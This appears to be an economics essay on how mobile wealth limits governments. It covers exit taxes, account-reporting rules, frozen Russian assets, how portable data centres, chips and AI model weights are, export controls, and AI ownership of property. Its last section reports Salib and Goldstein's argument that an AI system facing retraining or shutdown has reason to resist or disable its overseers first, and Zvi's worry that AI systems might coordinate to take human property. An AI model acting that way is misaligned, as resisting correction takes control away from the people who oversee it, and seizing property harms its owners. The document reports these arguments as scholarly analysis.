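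Iceland later used capital controls successfully. Its three big banks collapsed in October 2008, and the government soon stopped investors from taking their money out. Foreign creditors still had large claims on the failed banks. In 2015 the government threatened them with a 39 per cent tax unless they gave up part of what they were owed, and they agreed to settle. Iceland lifted nearly all its controls in 2017. It had the advantage of a small banking system and a currency that hardly anyone used elsewhere.

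China has kept capital controls for decades and lets each resident buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Even so, its official reserves fell from almost $4 trillion in 2014 to about $3 trillion at the start of 2017, as companies repaid foreign loans and some people and firms got money out by using relatives' allowances or overstating import payments. The government then checked transfers and foreign takeovers more strictly, and reserves stopped falling. China's controls don't prevent capital flight, but they slow it enough to give the government time to respond.

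### Taxing people who leave

An exit tax charges people who move abroad on the rise in value of assets they haven't sold. Suppose a founder owns shares that cost him almost nothing and are now worth 100, and his country taxes gains at 30 per cent when an owner sells. If there is no exit tax, he can move to a country that doesn't tax gains and sell there, and his old country gets nothing. An exit tax treats him as if he had sold on the day he left, so he owes about 30. This removes the tax saving from leaving just before a sale, though he can still save tax on later gains.

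Norway used to cancel the exit tax bill of owners who waited five years after leaving to sell. It ended that rule in November 2022 and later set a 12-year deadline for paying. Blandhol's model suggests that even a charge of 1 per cent of a company's market value would keep enough productive owners in Norway to make the wealth tax reform raise national output instead of lowering it. Nobody has yet observed such an effect.

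European Union countries have less freedom to tax people who leave, because their citizens have a right to move between member countries. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French exit tax that required people to pay, or provide guarantees, before they had sold their assets.

The United States goes further and taxes its citizens wherever they live. A billionaire can escape Californian taxes by moving to Nevada, but he would still owe federal taxes if he moved to Monaco. If he gives up his citizenship, he owes tax on his unrealized gains, currently at 23.8 per cent. Only a few thousand Americans renounce in a typical year. The system works partly because American citizenship is valuable and foreign banks need access to American markets. It is also a nuisance to ordinary Americans abroad, some of whom have trouble opening a bank account. Eritrea, the other well-known example,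 charges its citizens abroad 2 per cent of their income and can refuse to renew the passports of those who don't pay.

Heinrich Brüning's government introduced Germany's Reich Flight Tax in December 1931, during a banking crisis, to discourage rich people from leaving. It took 25 per cent of everything an emigrant owned if he had more than 200,000 Reichsmarks. After the Nazis came to power, they lowered the threshold to 50,000. They wanted Jews to emigrate, so they used the tax to plunder emigrants rather than to deter them. It raised about 1 million Reichsmarks in the financial year 1932–33 and 342 million in 1938–39.

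Emigrants then had to leave the rest in blocked German accounts. They could exchange it for foreign currency only through a state bank, which kept about 90 per cent by the middle of 1938 and 96 per cent by September 1939. A family with 100,000 Reichsmarks that left in mid-1938 would have lost 25,000 to the tax and another 67,500 in the exchange, leaving it the equivalent of 7,500 abroad. The Nazis inherited both the tax and the currency controls from governments that had introduced them to deal with a financial crisis. Owners who distrust an exit tax may therefore worry less about the government that introduces it than about a later one.

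### Finding hidden money

Adam Smith thought no people would tolerate the inquisition needed to discover how much capital a man had. Banks now report much of this information automatically. The United States passed a law in 2010 that makes foreign banks report accounts belonging to Americans. Other countries followed with the Common Reporting Standard, under which more than 100 governments send one another details of foreigners' accounts each year. If a Dane has an account in Singapore, the Danish tax office receives the details without having to request them.

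Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020) that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by 11.5 per cent. Some of the money seems to have moved to the United States, which hasn't joined and sends other countries less information than it receives. The EU Tax Observatory's figures suggest that the standard had a larger effect on the money that stayed in havens, because owners began to pay tax on it. Information exchange has probably done more than any capital control to stop people from escaping tax on money they move abroad. But the standard covers financial accounts, which leaves gaps such as houses.

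A government can also use this information to find out what its opponents own. Switzerland stopped sending such data to Russia in September 2022, but a Russian who had opened a Swiss account to keep money safe from the Kremlin might already have appeared in several years of reports.

Under the global minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, multinationals with yearly revenue above 750 million euros should pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country. If a company makes a profit of 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent, its home country can collect the missing 10. The haven then gains nothing by charging less than 15 per cent, since the company would pay the difference elsewhere.

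The OECD estimated in 2024 that the global minimum corporate tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. The EU Tax Observatory calculated that exemptions had already cut the expected revenue by more than half. In January 2026, after American pressure, the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules that let one country tax profits made in another. Those companies still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its own borders. The global minimum tax has made low company taxes less attractive, but it does not address billionaires who move abroad.

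### The frozen Russian assets

Wealth moved out of one government's reach comes within reach of another. The sanctions of 2022 froze the property of many rich Russians, some of whom had moved their money abroad partly to protect it from the Kremlin. By March 2023, an international task force had counted more than $58 billion in blocked assets. Owners of frozen property keep legal title to it but cannot sell or move it.

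Roman Abramovich sold Chelsea football club for £2.5 billion in 2022, and the proceeds went into a frozen British bank account. In December 2025 the British government was still threatening to sue him to get the money to Ukraine. The banker Mikhail Fridman, who had moved to London, needed official permission to spend his own money and went back to Moscow in 2023. He and his partner Petr Aven persuaded an EU court in 2024 to annul some of the decisions putting them on the sanctions list, but later decisions kept them on it. Few owners in Russia could expect to win such a case against their own government.

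Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of it was in the EU, largely at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The EU has used profits from this money to help Ukraine, and in December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite. But its members couldn't agree to use the reserves as well as the profits. Belgium feared that it would bear most of the cost if something went wrong, and the governments settled on an ordinary loan to Ukraine of 90 billion euros, as The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026) recounts.

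Fear of capital flight helps protect the Russian reserves held in Europe, even though Russia is a hostile state. Other governments keep money in Europe because they expect to get it back, and some might move it if the EU confiscated Russia's. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell some European bonds if the West seized the reserves.

Pressure to use the Russian assets has grown as Ukraine's costs have risen. Four EU countries renewed the campaign in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026), which put the assets in the EU at 210 billion euros. A summit on 27 November ended without agreement on a further loan of 45 billion euros, and Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, reported that leaders would return to it in mid-December. In early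 December the Dutch foreign ministry acknowledged no progress on the assets and Belgium was still resisting confiscation, according to Фенин (2026), in *Вести счеты* in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia.

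## Could data centres, chips and AI models leave a country?

The Russian reserves at Euroclear are entries in an account, and Moscow could have kept them in many other places. Some of an AI company's assets are harder to move than others. Its buildings and power lines have to stay where they are, but the most expensive part is machinery that would fit on cargo planes, and the models are files that would fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

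| Part | Can it go abroad? | What can the owner do without moving it? | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, building and power connection | No | Close it or sell it | More than ten years |
| Chips and servers | Yes, if a powered building is free elsewhere | Switch them off, or not replace them | Three to seven years |
| Model weights and code | Yes, as a copy | Delete the copy at home, or stop updating it | Until better models appear |
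| Skilled staff | Yes, if they agree to go | Nothing, though the staff can stop working | A career |
| Legal seat and shares | Yes, on paper | Sell the shares | No fixed limit |

### Buildings and chips

A data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment draws about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical American one costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the building costs spread over the years of use, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, 60 per cent of it for servers.

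Epoch AI's method implies that servers and networking account for roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion, and the building, substation and cables for the other $14 billion. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook* similarly puts servers at about 60 per cent of capital spending. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the broker Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt building, before any hardware, costs $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States.

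A data centre's building, like a field, has a σ close to 1. The power connection may be the most valuable part of the site, because getting a new one can take years.

Chips are much easier to move than the data centres that house them. Epoch AI's model uses Nvidia racks that each hold 72 AI chips and weigh about 1.4 tonnes. A gigawatt can power around 7,500 of these racks, which together weigh some 10,000 tonnes and are worth more than $2 million a tonne. The largest cargo planes could carry them all in roughly a hundred flights. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

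But the chips are useless without a building that has enough power and cooling. Equipment worth $24 billion costs its owner about $5.8 billion for every year it sits idle. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year at the prices and usage Epoch AI assumes, so doubling the price would raise the data centre's total cost by only 7 per cent. For an owner who wants to leave, finding a powered building quickly therefore matters more than finding a cheap one.

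If new chips keep 80 per cent of their value after a move, the owner of a new $38 billion data centre could take $19 billion abroad, which makes σ about 0.5. Four years later, most of the chips' value has gone, but the building has kept most of its value. If the chips are now worth $5 billion and the building $10 billion, σ is almost 0.75. A larger share of the data centre's value is now tied to its location, as with a mine. Yet its owner finds it easiest to leave at this point, because he is about to decide whether to buy new chips.

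### Leaving by not replacing the chips

Companies disagree about how long AI equipment lasts. In January 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, because AI technology was changing faster. In the same month Meta raised its own figure to five and a half years. Old chips can often still do less demanding work, so their useful life also depends on what customers will pay for. Epoch AI calculates that the data centre it modelled would cost about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

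The need for new chips limits what a government can take from a data centre. Suppose the one-gigawatt site earns $10 billion a year and costs $0.9 billion a year to run. Recovering the cost of the equipment takes another $5.8 billion a year if it lasts about five years, and recovering the cost of the building takes $1.8 billion a year, which leaves $1.5 billion.

| Stage | Most the government can take each year |
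|---|---|
| Before the company builds | $1.5 billion |
| Chips installed and free to leave | $3.3 billion |
| Chips installed, but the government won't let them out | $9.1 billion |
| Chips due for replacement | $3.3 billion |

Once the building exists, its owner will keep using it even if he never recovers what it cost, which raises the ceiling on the tax to $3.3 billion, assuming the chips could earn their $5.8 billion in someone else's building abroad. If the government stops the chips from leaving, the owner will run them at any tax below $9.1 billion, because he has already paid for them. This is the obsolescing bargain again, but it lasts only as long as the chips do. The owner won't spend another $24 billion on new chips unless he expects to get it back, so the ceiling then returns to $3.3 billion.

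An impatient government may still decide to take as much as it can from the owner. At $9.1 billion a year, it would collect about $45 billion in five years, and at $3.3 billion a year, collecting that much would take almost 14 years. The owner can reduce the temptation by replacing a fifth of the chips every year, so that some are always close to wearing out. A government that took everything it could would then get only about $27 billion before all the chips stopped working.

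For now, a government that wants to attract new data centres also has a strong reason to treat existing ones well, because the new ones may be much larger. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the record grows about tenfold in two years.

That reason would weaken if the building boom slowed. Epoch AI also found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can't keep expanding at this pace without borrowing more or earning much more. A government that expected no more large projects would risk losing only the investment that replaces existing chips.

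### Copying a model

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte. Its owner could send it abroad in about 13 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second. By the usual measure, the model is as mobile as wealth can be, with a σ of zero.

The threat to leave works because a country loses whatever leaves. If a merchant ships his silver from Antwerp to Amsterdam, Antwerp no longer has it. But a company that sends a copy of its AI model abroad still has the original on its servers at home, where the government may be able to seize it.

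Suppose a model earns 10 a year in its home country. If the company can delete every copy there before officials arrive, the country loses the whole 10 when the company leaves. If the government gets hold of a working copy and has enough chips and engineers to run it, the country may lose very little at first. The company is equally able to move the model in both cases, so its bargaining power comes from being able to deny the model to the country it leaves.

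A company whose AI model has been seized may still be able to withhold the next version. The seized model becomes outdated as competitors release better ones, and a government that can't train a successor will eventually fall behind. This protects the company in the same way that reliance on imported parts protects a factory from seizure, but only while the company stays ahead.

A model can also spread abroad without helping its owner escape its government. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, and American cloud companies were offering it to customers within days. DeepSeek became famous, but its staff and offices were still in China, under the same government. It also could no longer take R1 away from anyone. The same is true when a model is stolen, except that the owner gains no recognition.

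### Staff and legal seats

A government can seize a model's weights but not the knowledge of the people who trained it. Researchers can resign, and many could find work in another country. But a company can't relocate them the way it can relocate chips, because each person decides whether to go, and much of the team may prefer to stay near their children's schools. Governments can also make it harder for researchers to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

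Moving a company's legal seat is mostly paperwork, and governments have learned to disregard it. Under American law, if the shareholders of an American company end up with 80 per cent or more of a new foreign parent, the parent still counts as American for tax. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

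Shares are the most mobile part of an AI company for their owner, who can sell them in seconds or keep them while living in Monaco. That helps the owner escape a personal tax like California's Proposition 40, but it doesn't move the servers, and the government can still tax the company.

### Who controls the world's computing power?

Governments often want data centres on their own territory so that foreigners can't control them. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much AI computing power each country has on its territory, and which countries the data centres' owners and chip suppliers come from.

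Nine large cloud companies, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market, ran 225 "cloud regions", each a cluster of large data centres. Of these regions, 132 had AI chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had equipment suitable for training models. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

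American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, The Decoder reported. So at least 61 of the American companies' regions were outside the United States, and Europe hosted far more AI computing than its own cloud companies ran. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, an American company that has nearly all of them made in Taiwan.

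These figures give a small region the same weight as a huge one, and they leave out smaller cloud companies and private data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of owner and weights projects by the money involved. It uses public reports of 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total.

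American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 per cent of the total value. Projects with confirmed domestic operators made up only 11 per cent. Every project whose AI chips were identified in the reports used at least some American designs.

About 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity was in the United States. Richardson and colleagues add 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere and estimate that the American government could claim some legal authority over about 76 per cent of the total. This figure is rough, and may be too low because they could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, some of which may belong to American companies. China's secrecy about its data centres, however, pushes the estimate up. Their data also end in 2024, before many of the largest projects.

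More countries are now trying to build AI without foreign partners. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from a Washington think tank, reports that the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026, though some of those projects may have undisclosed partners. Nvidia supplied chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index.

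### Three governments, one data centre

A Gulf state has power over an American cloud company's data centre there because the building is on its territory. The state can tax the data centre, cut off its electricity, send in the police or stop trucks from taking the chips to the airport.

The company's home government can also give it orders. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Home governments can also tax a company's foreign profits or forbid it to serve certain customers. The home and host governments may give conflicting orders. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim gives a government actual control only if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates.

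The government that controls the supply of chips can decide whether a data centre gets any. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) spent years persuading American officials to let it buy the best ones. When an American company runs the data centre, the United States is both the company's home government and the one that controls the chips, so it is in a much stronger position than the host country in any long dispute.

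If the host seized such a data centre, it would get valuable machines but might not be able to use them fully. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal control of a system from the practical ability to run it, and the host might have only legal control. The company could lock its accounts, erase its models and call its engineers home. The host might hire other engineers and run a freely available model on the chips, but the US government could refuse to license replacements. Iran was in a similar position in 1951, when it held the refinery at Abadan but not the tankers. Iran still had its oil in the ground years later, but a data centre's chips would be nearly worthless after that long.

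Vili Lehdonvirta expects countries that produce computing power to gain the kind of influence oil producers have, according to ITPro. The comparison fits the United States better than most countries that host data centres. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) also compares efforts to gain national control of AI with the earlier fight for control of oil. But a nationalized data centre, unlike a nationalized oilfield, would need new chips every few years.

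The arrangement protects the company from its host by making it depend on its home government. In June 2026 Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an American directive against their use by foreign nationals (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Brittany Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The company could have copied its models to another continent within an hour, but it complied because the American government had power over its people and its business.

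### Drones in the Gulf

Iran's war with the United States and Israel showed how exposed a fixed site can be. In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged one nearby in Bahrain. Water from fire crews caused further damage. A second group of facilities in Bahrain failed in April, taking Amazon's whole region there offline.

In September Amazon admitted that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Amazon said that most customers in both countries had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

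The customers of a damaged data centre could leave much more easily than its owner could. A bank in Dubai can run the same software in Frankfurt with a slightly longer delay, if its regulator allows this and the bank has kept a copy of its records. This matters for seizure as well as for war, because a government that takes over a data centre may find that the paying customers have gone.

It is less clear whether Iran chose these targets because American companies owned them. Markovic writes that Gulf states became targets because they hosted American military bases, while the Wall Street Journal described the data centres themselves as targets. If the owner's nationality did matter, American ownership attracts attacks from America's enemies as well as protection from the US government.

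The damage was small compared with the $220 billion Amazon had committed to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The loss of confidence could be more serious for a Gulf state that hopes to get part of its income from data centres after oil.

### Closing the exits

The American and Chinese governments have both begun to restrict where AI wealth can go. Both cite their rivalry as the main reason, but the rules also make it harder for their own companies to leave.

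On 20 November 2026 President Trump announced "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He said that companies could still build abroad if they paid, but also that he would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He named no rate or starting date and said he hadn't yet told his officials. They do not appear to have published details since.

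If the tax came into force, it would weaken companies' threat to build abroad. Suppose a foreign host takes 10 per cent of the profit and Washington adds a penalty of 20 per cent. If the sites are otherwise equally good, a company would accept a tax of up to 30 per cent at home instead of 10.

The penalty would fall only on American companies, so others could take their place. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treats the threat as a risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Essaid's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) suggests that Gulf technology companies could gain from the uncertainty. These companies would still need chips, in most cases American ones.

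The United States also restricts who may use those chips. Chinese AI companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres that they could not legally import. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The owner of a data centre in Malaysia may therefore have to choose between its Chinese customers and its next delivery of chips, although neither the owner nor the customers are American. The Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely, according to the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

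China is trying to keep some AI technology at home. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites and apps. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in Singapore, but it could keep selling access to foreigners from servers in China, where the government can reach both the model and the income.

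The draft exempts technology that companies have already published, partly as a concession to open research and partly because licensing cannot bring back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Export controls on models work best before release, while a few companies hold the only copies. Even then, officials have to find out about a transfer that takes 13 minutes. Chips are easier to police because they are heavy and come from very few suppliers.

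### Choosing a host before building

AI companies may be less tied to a country than they seem, because they do much of their bargaining before they build anything. The World Bank describes computing power as highly tradable across borders and estimates that the United States supplies 87 per cent of the world's exports of cloud computing. A data centre that trains models can be thousands of miles from its users, so a company can have many possible hosts compete for it.

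American states already compete in this way. Many reduce property taxes for data centres, and most exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, which is why Epoch AI leaves sales tax out of its model. At a rate of 6 per cent, the exemption would be worth about $1.4 billion for a one-gigawatt site, more than the site costs to run for a year. It is worth a similar amount each time the owners replace the chips, so they can bargain again every few years, which mine owners can seldom do once they have dug a shaft.

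The UAE's largest project also shows how much freedom a company has before it commits. In May 2025 Emirati leaders announced plans for a five-gigawatt complex, and officials said OpenAI would be its first tenant and eventually take one gigawatt of the capacity. By September 2026 OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, up to $38 billion of investment may depend on that lease. The Journal's sources did not attribute the delay to the drones.

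Companies benefit from competition between hosts only if enough places can accommodate them. Brookings (2026) lists energy among AI's choke points, along with minerals, hardware and talent, and advises countries to rely on several partners because none can supply everything alone. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks in 12 per cent of the projects they studied, most often because of local politics and regulation or shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. The figure was 27 per cent in Ireland and 25 per cent in the Netherlands, which had both attracted many data centres.

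In the United States, anger about data centres and electricity prices helped elect Democrats in 2026 who had promised to restrict data centres. Companies have responded by promising to take fewer public subsidies, keep fewer secrets and pay more to the communities that accept them, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). Trump told those communities to "make them pay you" on the day he threatened to tax companies for building abroad.

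## Would wealth held by AI systems or a few AI companies still restrain governments?

People own the companies that bargain with states and towns over data centres, and governments can tax those people and summon them to court. AI systems may take over more of these companies' decisions, and some AI systems may come to control large sums of money. A government would then face an owner with no family, passport or home, although the law doesn't yet recognize AI systems as owners.

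### What can an AI system own?

AI systems cannot currently own anything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes them as the property of the companies that create them. Whatever an AI system controls therefore belongs to a person, a company or a trust. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an online following. The bot couldn't legally own the money, so people looked after it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

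The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, hand its decisions to software and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept a company with no human behind it. Even if courts did, the company would probably need a bank, and a judge could order the bank to hand over the company's money.

Wealth held by an AI system is about as mobile as its legal owner's other wealth. An AI system that manages a billion dollars for a Delaware company might move the money to Singapore in seconds, but the company would still owe American tax.

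### The case for property rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Their main aim is to protect humans. They consider future systems that match human abilities and have goals of their own. A company whose AI system shares 40 per cent of its goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent, so the company has a strong reason to switch off or retrain its current system. The system has an equally strong reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

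Threatening the system with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise not to shut it down would be hard to believe, since people could break it later. Salib and Goldstein think trade would work better. An AI system might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power, and each deal would give both sides a reason to want another.

The reasoning that kept the ruler from robbing the merchants could also keep people from seizing an AI system's wealth. Suppose an AI system owns assets worth 100, and trading with it is worth 8 a year to people. At 5 per cent interest, that future trade is worth 160 today, so people would lose by seizing the assets and ending the trade. But the same reasoning could lead the AI system to seize people's assets. If people own 100 and trading with them is worth only 1 a year to the AI system, that trade is worth 20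 today, and the system would gain by taking what they own.

Salib and Goldstein answer that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if AI systems were better at every task, they might gain by leaving people the tasks at which people are least far behind. Both sides would then gain from trade, but they would also have to gain more than either could get by force.

Another objection is that AI systems would end up owning nearly everything. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi expects this if the law lets them own capital, because they would be the best investors. He also thinks they might eventually coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's. But he accepts that AI systems would find it hard to do business without property rights. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that these rights would lay the groundwork for better economic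 outcomes.

Some lawyers and engineers have a more immediate worry, that manufacturers could use legal personhood for AI to escape liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly for this reason. A company could give a risky AI system its own legal identity and very little money, and anyone the system harmed would have little to claim.

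### An owner that needs a host

If AI systems gained property rights, their shares and bank balances would be as mobile as anyone else's. But an AI system can do nothing without computing power, so it would still depend on chips in a building, and the government there would have some power over it. That government could order the data centre to stop running the system until it paid its taxes, much as King John got at hidden money by imprisoning its owner.

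Suppose an AI system owns shares worth 1,000 in foreign accounts. It earns 100 a year from its work and pays 40 for computing power. If a data centre in another country would charge 50 a year to run it, the host government can take 10 a year before the system would be better off moving. If no other country will accept it, the host can take up to 60 a year from its work and can demand some of the 1,000 as well. The shares are equally mobile in both cases, so the system's bargaining power depends on how many countries will accept it.

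Trammell and Patel suggest in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that new technology may let capital operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. But ships are subject to the jurisdiction of the country whose flag they fly, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 a country keeps jurisdiction over the space objects it has registered. An owner would still need a host country, though it might be able to choose one, as shipowners do when they register in Panama or Liberia.

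### Three cases

Bates, Lien and Boix wrote about kings, merchants and voters, so the predictions below are inferences from their models. These predictions apply whether the owners are people or AI systems with legal rights.

Suppose AI has made wages negligible, and a tenth of the people own all the capital. Each owner has 10, so the average is 1, as in the earlier examples of Boix's model. Voters who own nothing want the highest tax they can get. If the wealth can't leave, they set the tax at 100 per cent, even though this wastes half of all income. If moving the wealth would cost its owners a tenth of its value, the most they can set is 10 per cent.

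| Wealth | Cost of repression to each owner | Tax in a democracy | Owner's income in a democracy | Owner's income under repression | Everyone else's income in a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile (σ = 0.1) | 2 | 10% | 9.10 | 8.00 | 0.10 |
| Fixed (σ = 1) | 2 | 100% | 0.50 | 8.00 | 0.50 |
| Mobile (σ = 0.1) | 0.5 | 10% | 9.10 | 9.50 | 0.10 |
| Fixed (σ = 1) | 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 9.50 | 0.50 |

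#### Mobile wealth with many willing hosts

When AI wealth is mobile and many countries want it, Boix's model predicts that its owners will accept democracy if repression costs them 2. Everyone else then gets about 0.10 each, compared with nothing under repression. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same tax would give each person about 0.95, almost the average income before the growth, which may be enough to live on. But if repression still cost only 2, that would be small relative to the owners' wealth, and they would prefer repression to a 10 per cent tax.

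In Bates and Lien's model, governments would compete to please these owners. Suppose the AI owners' tax base is nine times everyone else's and responds as strongly to tax as the mobile group's did in the earlier example. A policy favour worth ten percentage points of tax would bring in 49.5 from the AI owners but only 5 from everyone else. The government would have good reason to give the AI owners the policies they want, even when most people want the opposite.

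Competition among host countries is the assumption most likely to fail. Few places have enough spare electricity for large data centres, most of the best chips depend on American designs, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to restrict where AI wealth can go. If the remaining hosts agreed on a tax, there would be nowhere with a lower tax to move the wealth, however easy it was to move.

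#### Fixed wealth in one or two states

The two models give different predictions when AI wealth is stuck in one or two countries. If that wealth hardly responds to tax, so that e, the measure of response in the Bates and Lien example, is only 0.05, the same favour to the AI owners would bring in 4.5, slightly less than the 5 from everyone else. A revenue-seeking ruler could tax the AI owners very heavily and would do better to listen to other people. In Boix's model, however, the owners would lose almost everything in a democracy, so they would pay for repression.

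The models lead to different answers because Bates and Lien start with a ruler independent of the owners, while Boix starts with the owners in power. A country with strong elections and courts before the wealth arrives is closer to Bates and Lien's case, but the owners would still have a strong motive to weaken elections or limit what voters can tax.

The assumption that the wealth stays in place is the most likely to fail. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year, so a government that took all the income would soon have little left to tax. If a second country could host the chips, the owners could buy their next ones there, and the two governments would again compete for their investment. The remaining countries would have no AI wealth to tax and no means of threatening its owners.

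#### Owners who control the government

If the owners also run the government, Bates and Lien's bargain disappears, because the ruler already has the revenue and doesn't need to offer anyone else a say. Other people could move their savings abroad, but the loss would barely affect him. Boix's model also predicts dictatorship, because a 100 per cent tax would cost the owners far more than repression would.

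That prediction could be wrong if repression were very expensive. Each owner has 10 and would get 0.50 in a democracy, so he would accept democracy only if repression cost him more than 9.5. But AI may make repression cheaper. Trammell and Patel note that a ruling elite with a robotic army would need no popular support to put down a revolution. Cheap repression would also undermine the more hopeful prediction about mobile wealth, because an owner prefers repression to a 10 per cent tax when it costs him less than about 0.9.

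The assumption that the owners would act together is more doubtful. An AI company that feared a rival's influence over the government might want independent courts and a parliament with real power, much as Ansell and Samuels think new industrialists wanted protection from old elites. Some owners would therefore have a reason to support limits on government, though not necessarily votes for everyone.

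### Taxing AI capital

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask how governments could pay for themselves if AI did most of the work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect taxes on wages to become much less useful. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of national output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's willingness to work responds to their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but only 9.5 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

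Governments would first shift to taxes on consumption. Like Przeworski and Wallerstein's tax on profits taken out of a business, a consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't penalize saving. It also depends on where an owner spends his money, so he couldn't avoid it by moving his servers abroad. But a billionaire can avoid it by spending his money in Monaco, and someone who reinvests nearly everything pays very little.

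Korinek and Lockwood then consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. The government could raise little by taxing wages or human consumption. They compare the AI's capital to a growing tree and ask how much people should harvest each year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year.

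Suppose the capital starts at 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax takes 4.8 in the first year and leaves 115.2. A 10 per cent tax takes 12 and leaves 108. The higher tax raises more at first, but after about 15 years the lower one raises more each year, because it has left more capital to grow. The 4 per cent figure depends on how willing people are to wait. With a more common assumption about this, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 per cent.

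The model has only one government, so capital can't escape abroad. Adding a second country changes the result considerably. Suppose the second country taxes capital at 1 per cent a year instead of 4, and moving there would destroy 30 per cent of the capital. An owner who moved and reinvested everything would be richer after about 12 years than if they had stayed. A patient AI owner would therefore leave over a tax difference that a person planning to retire might ignore.

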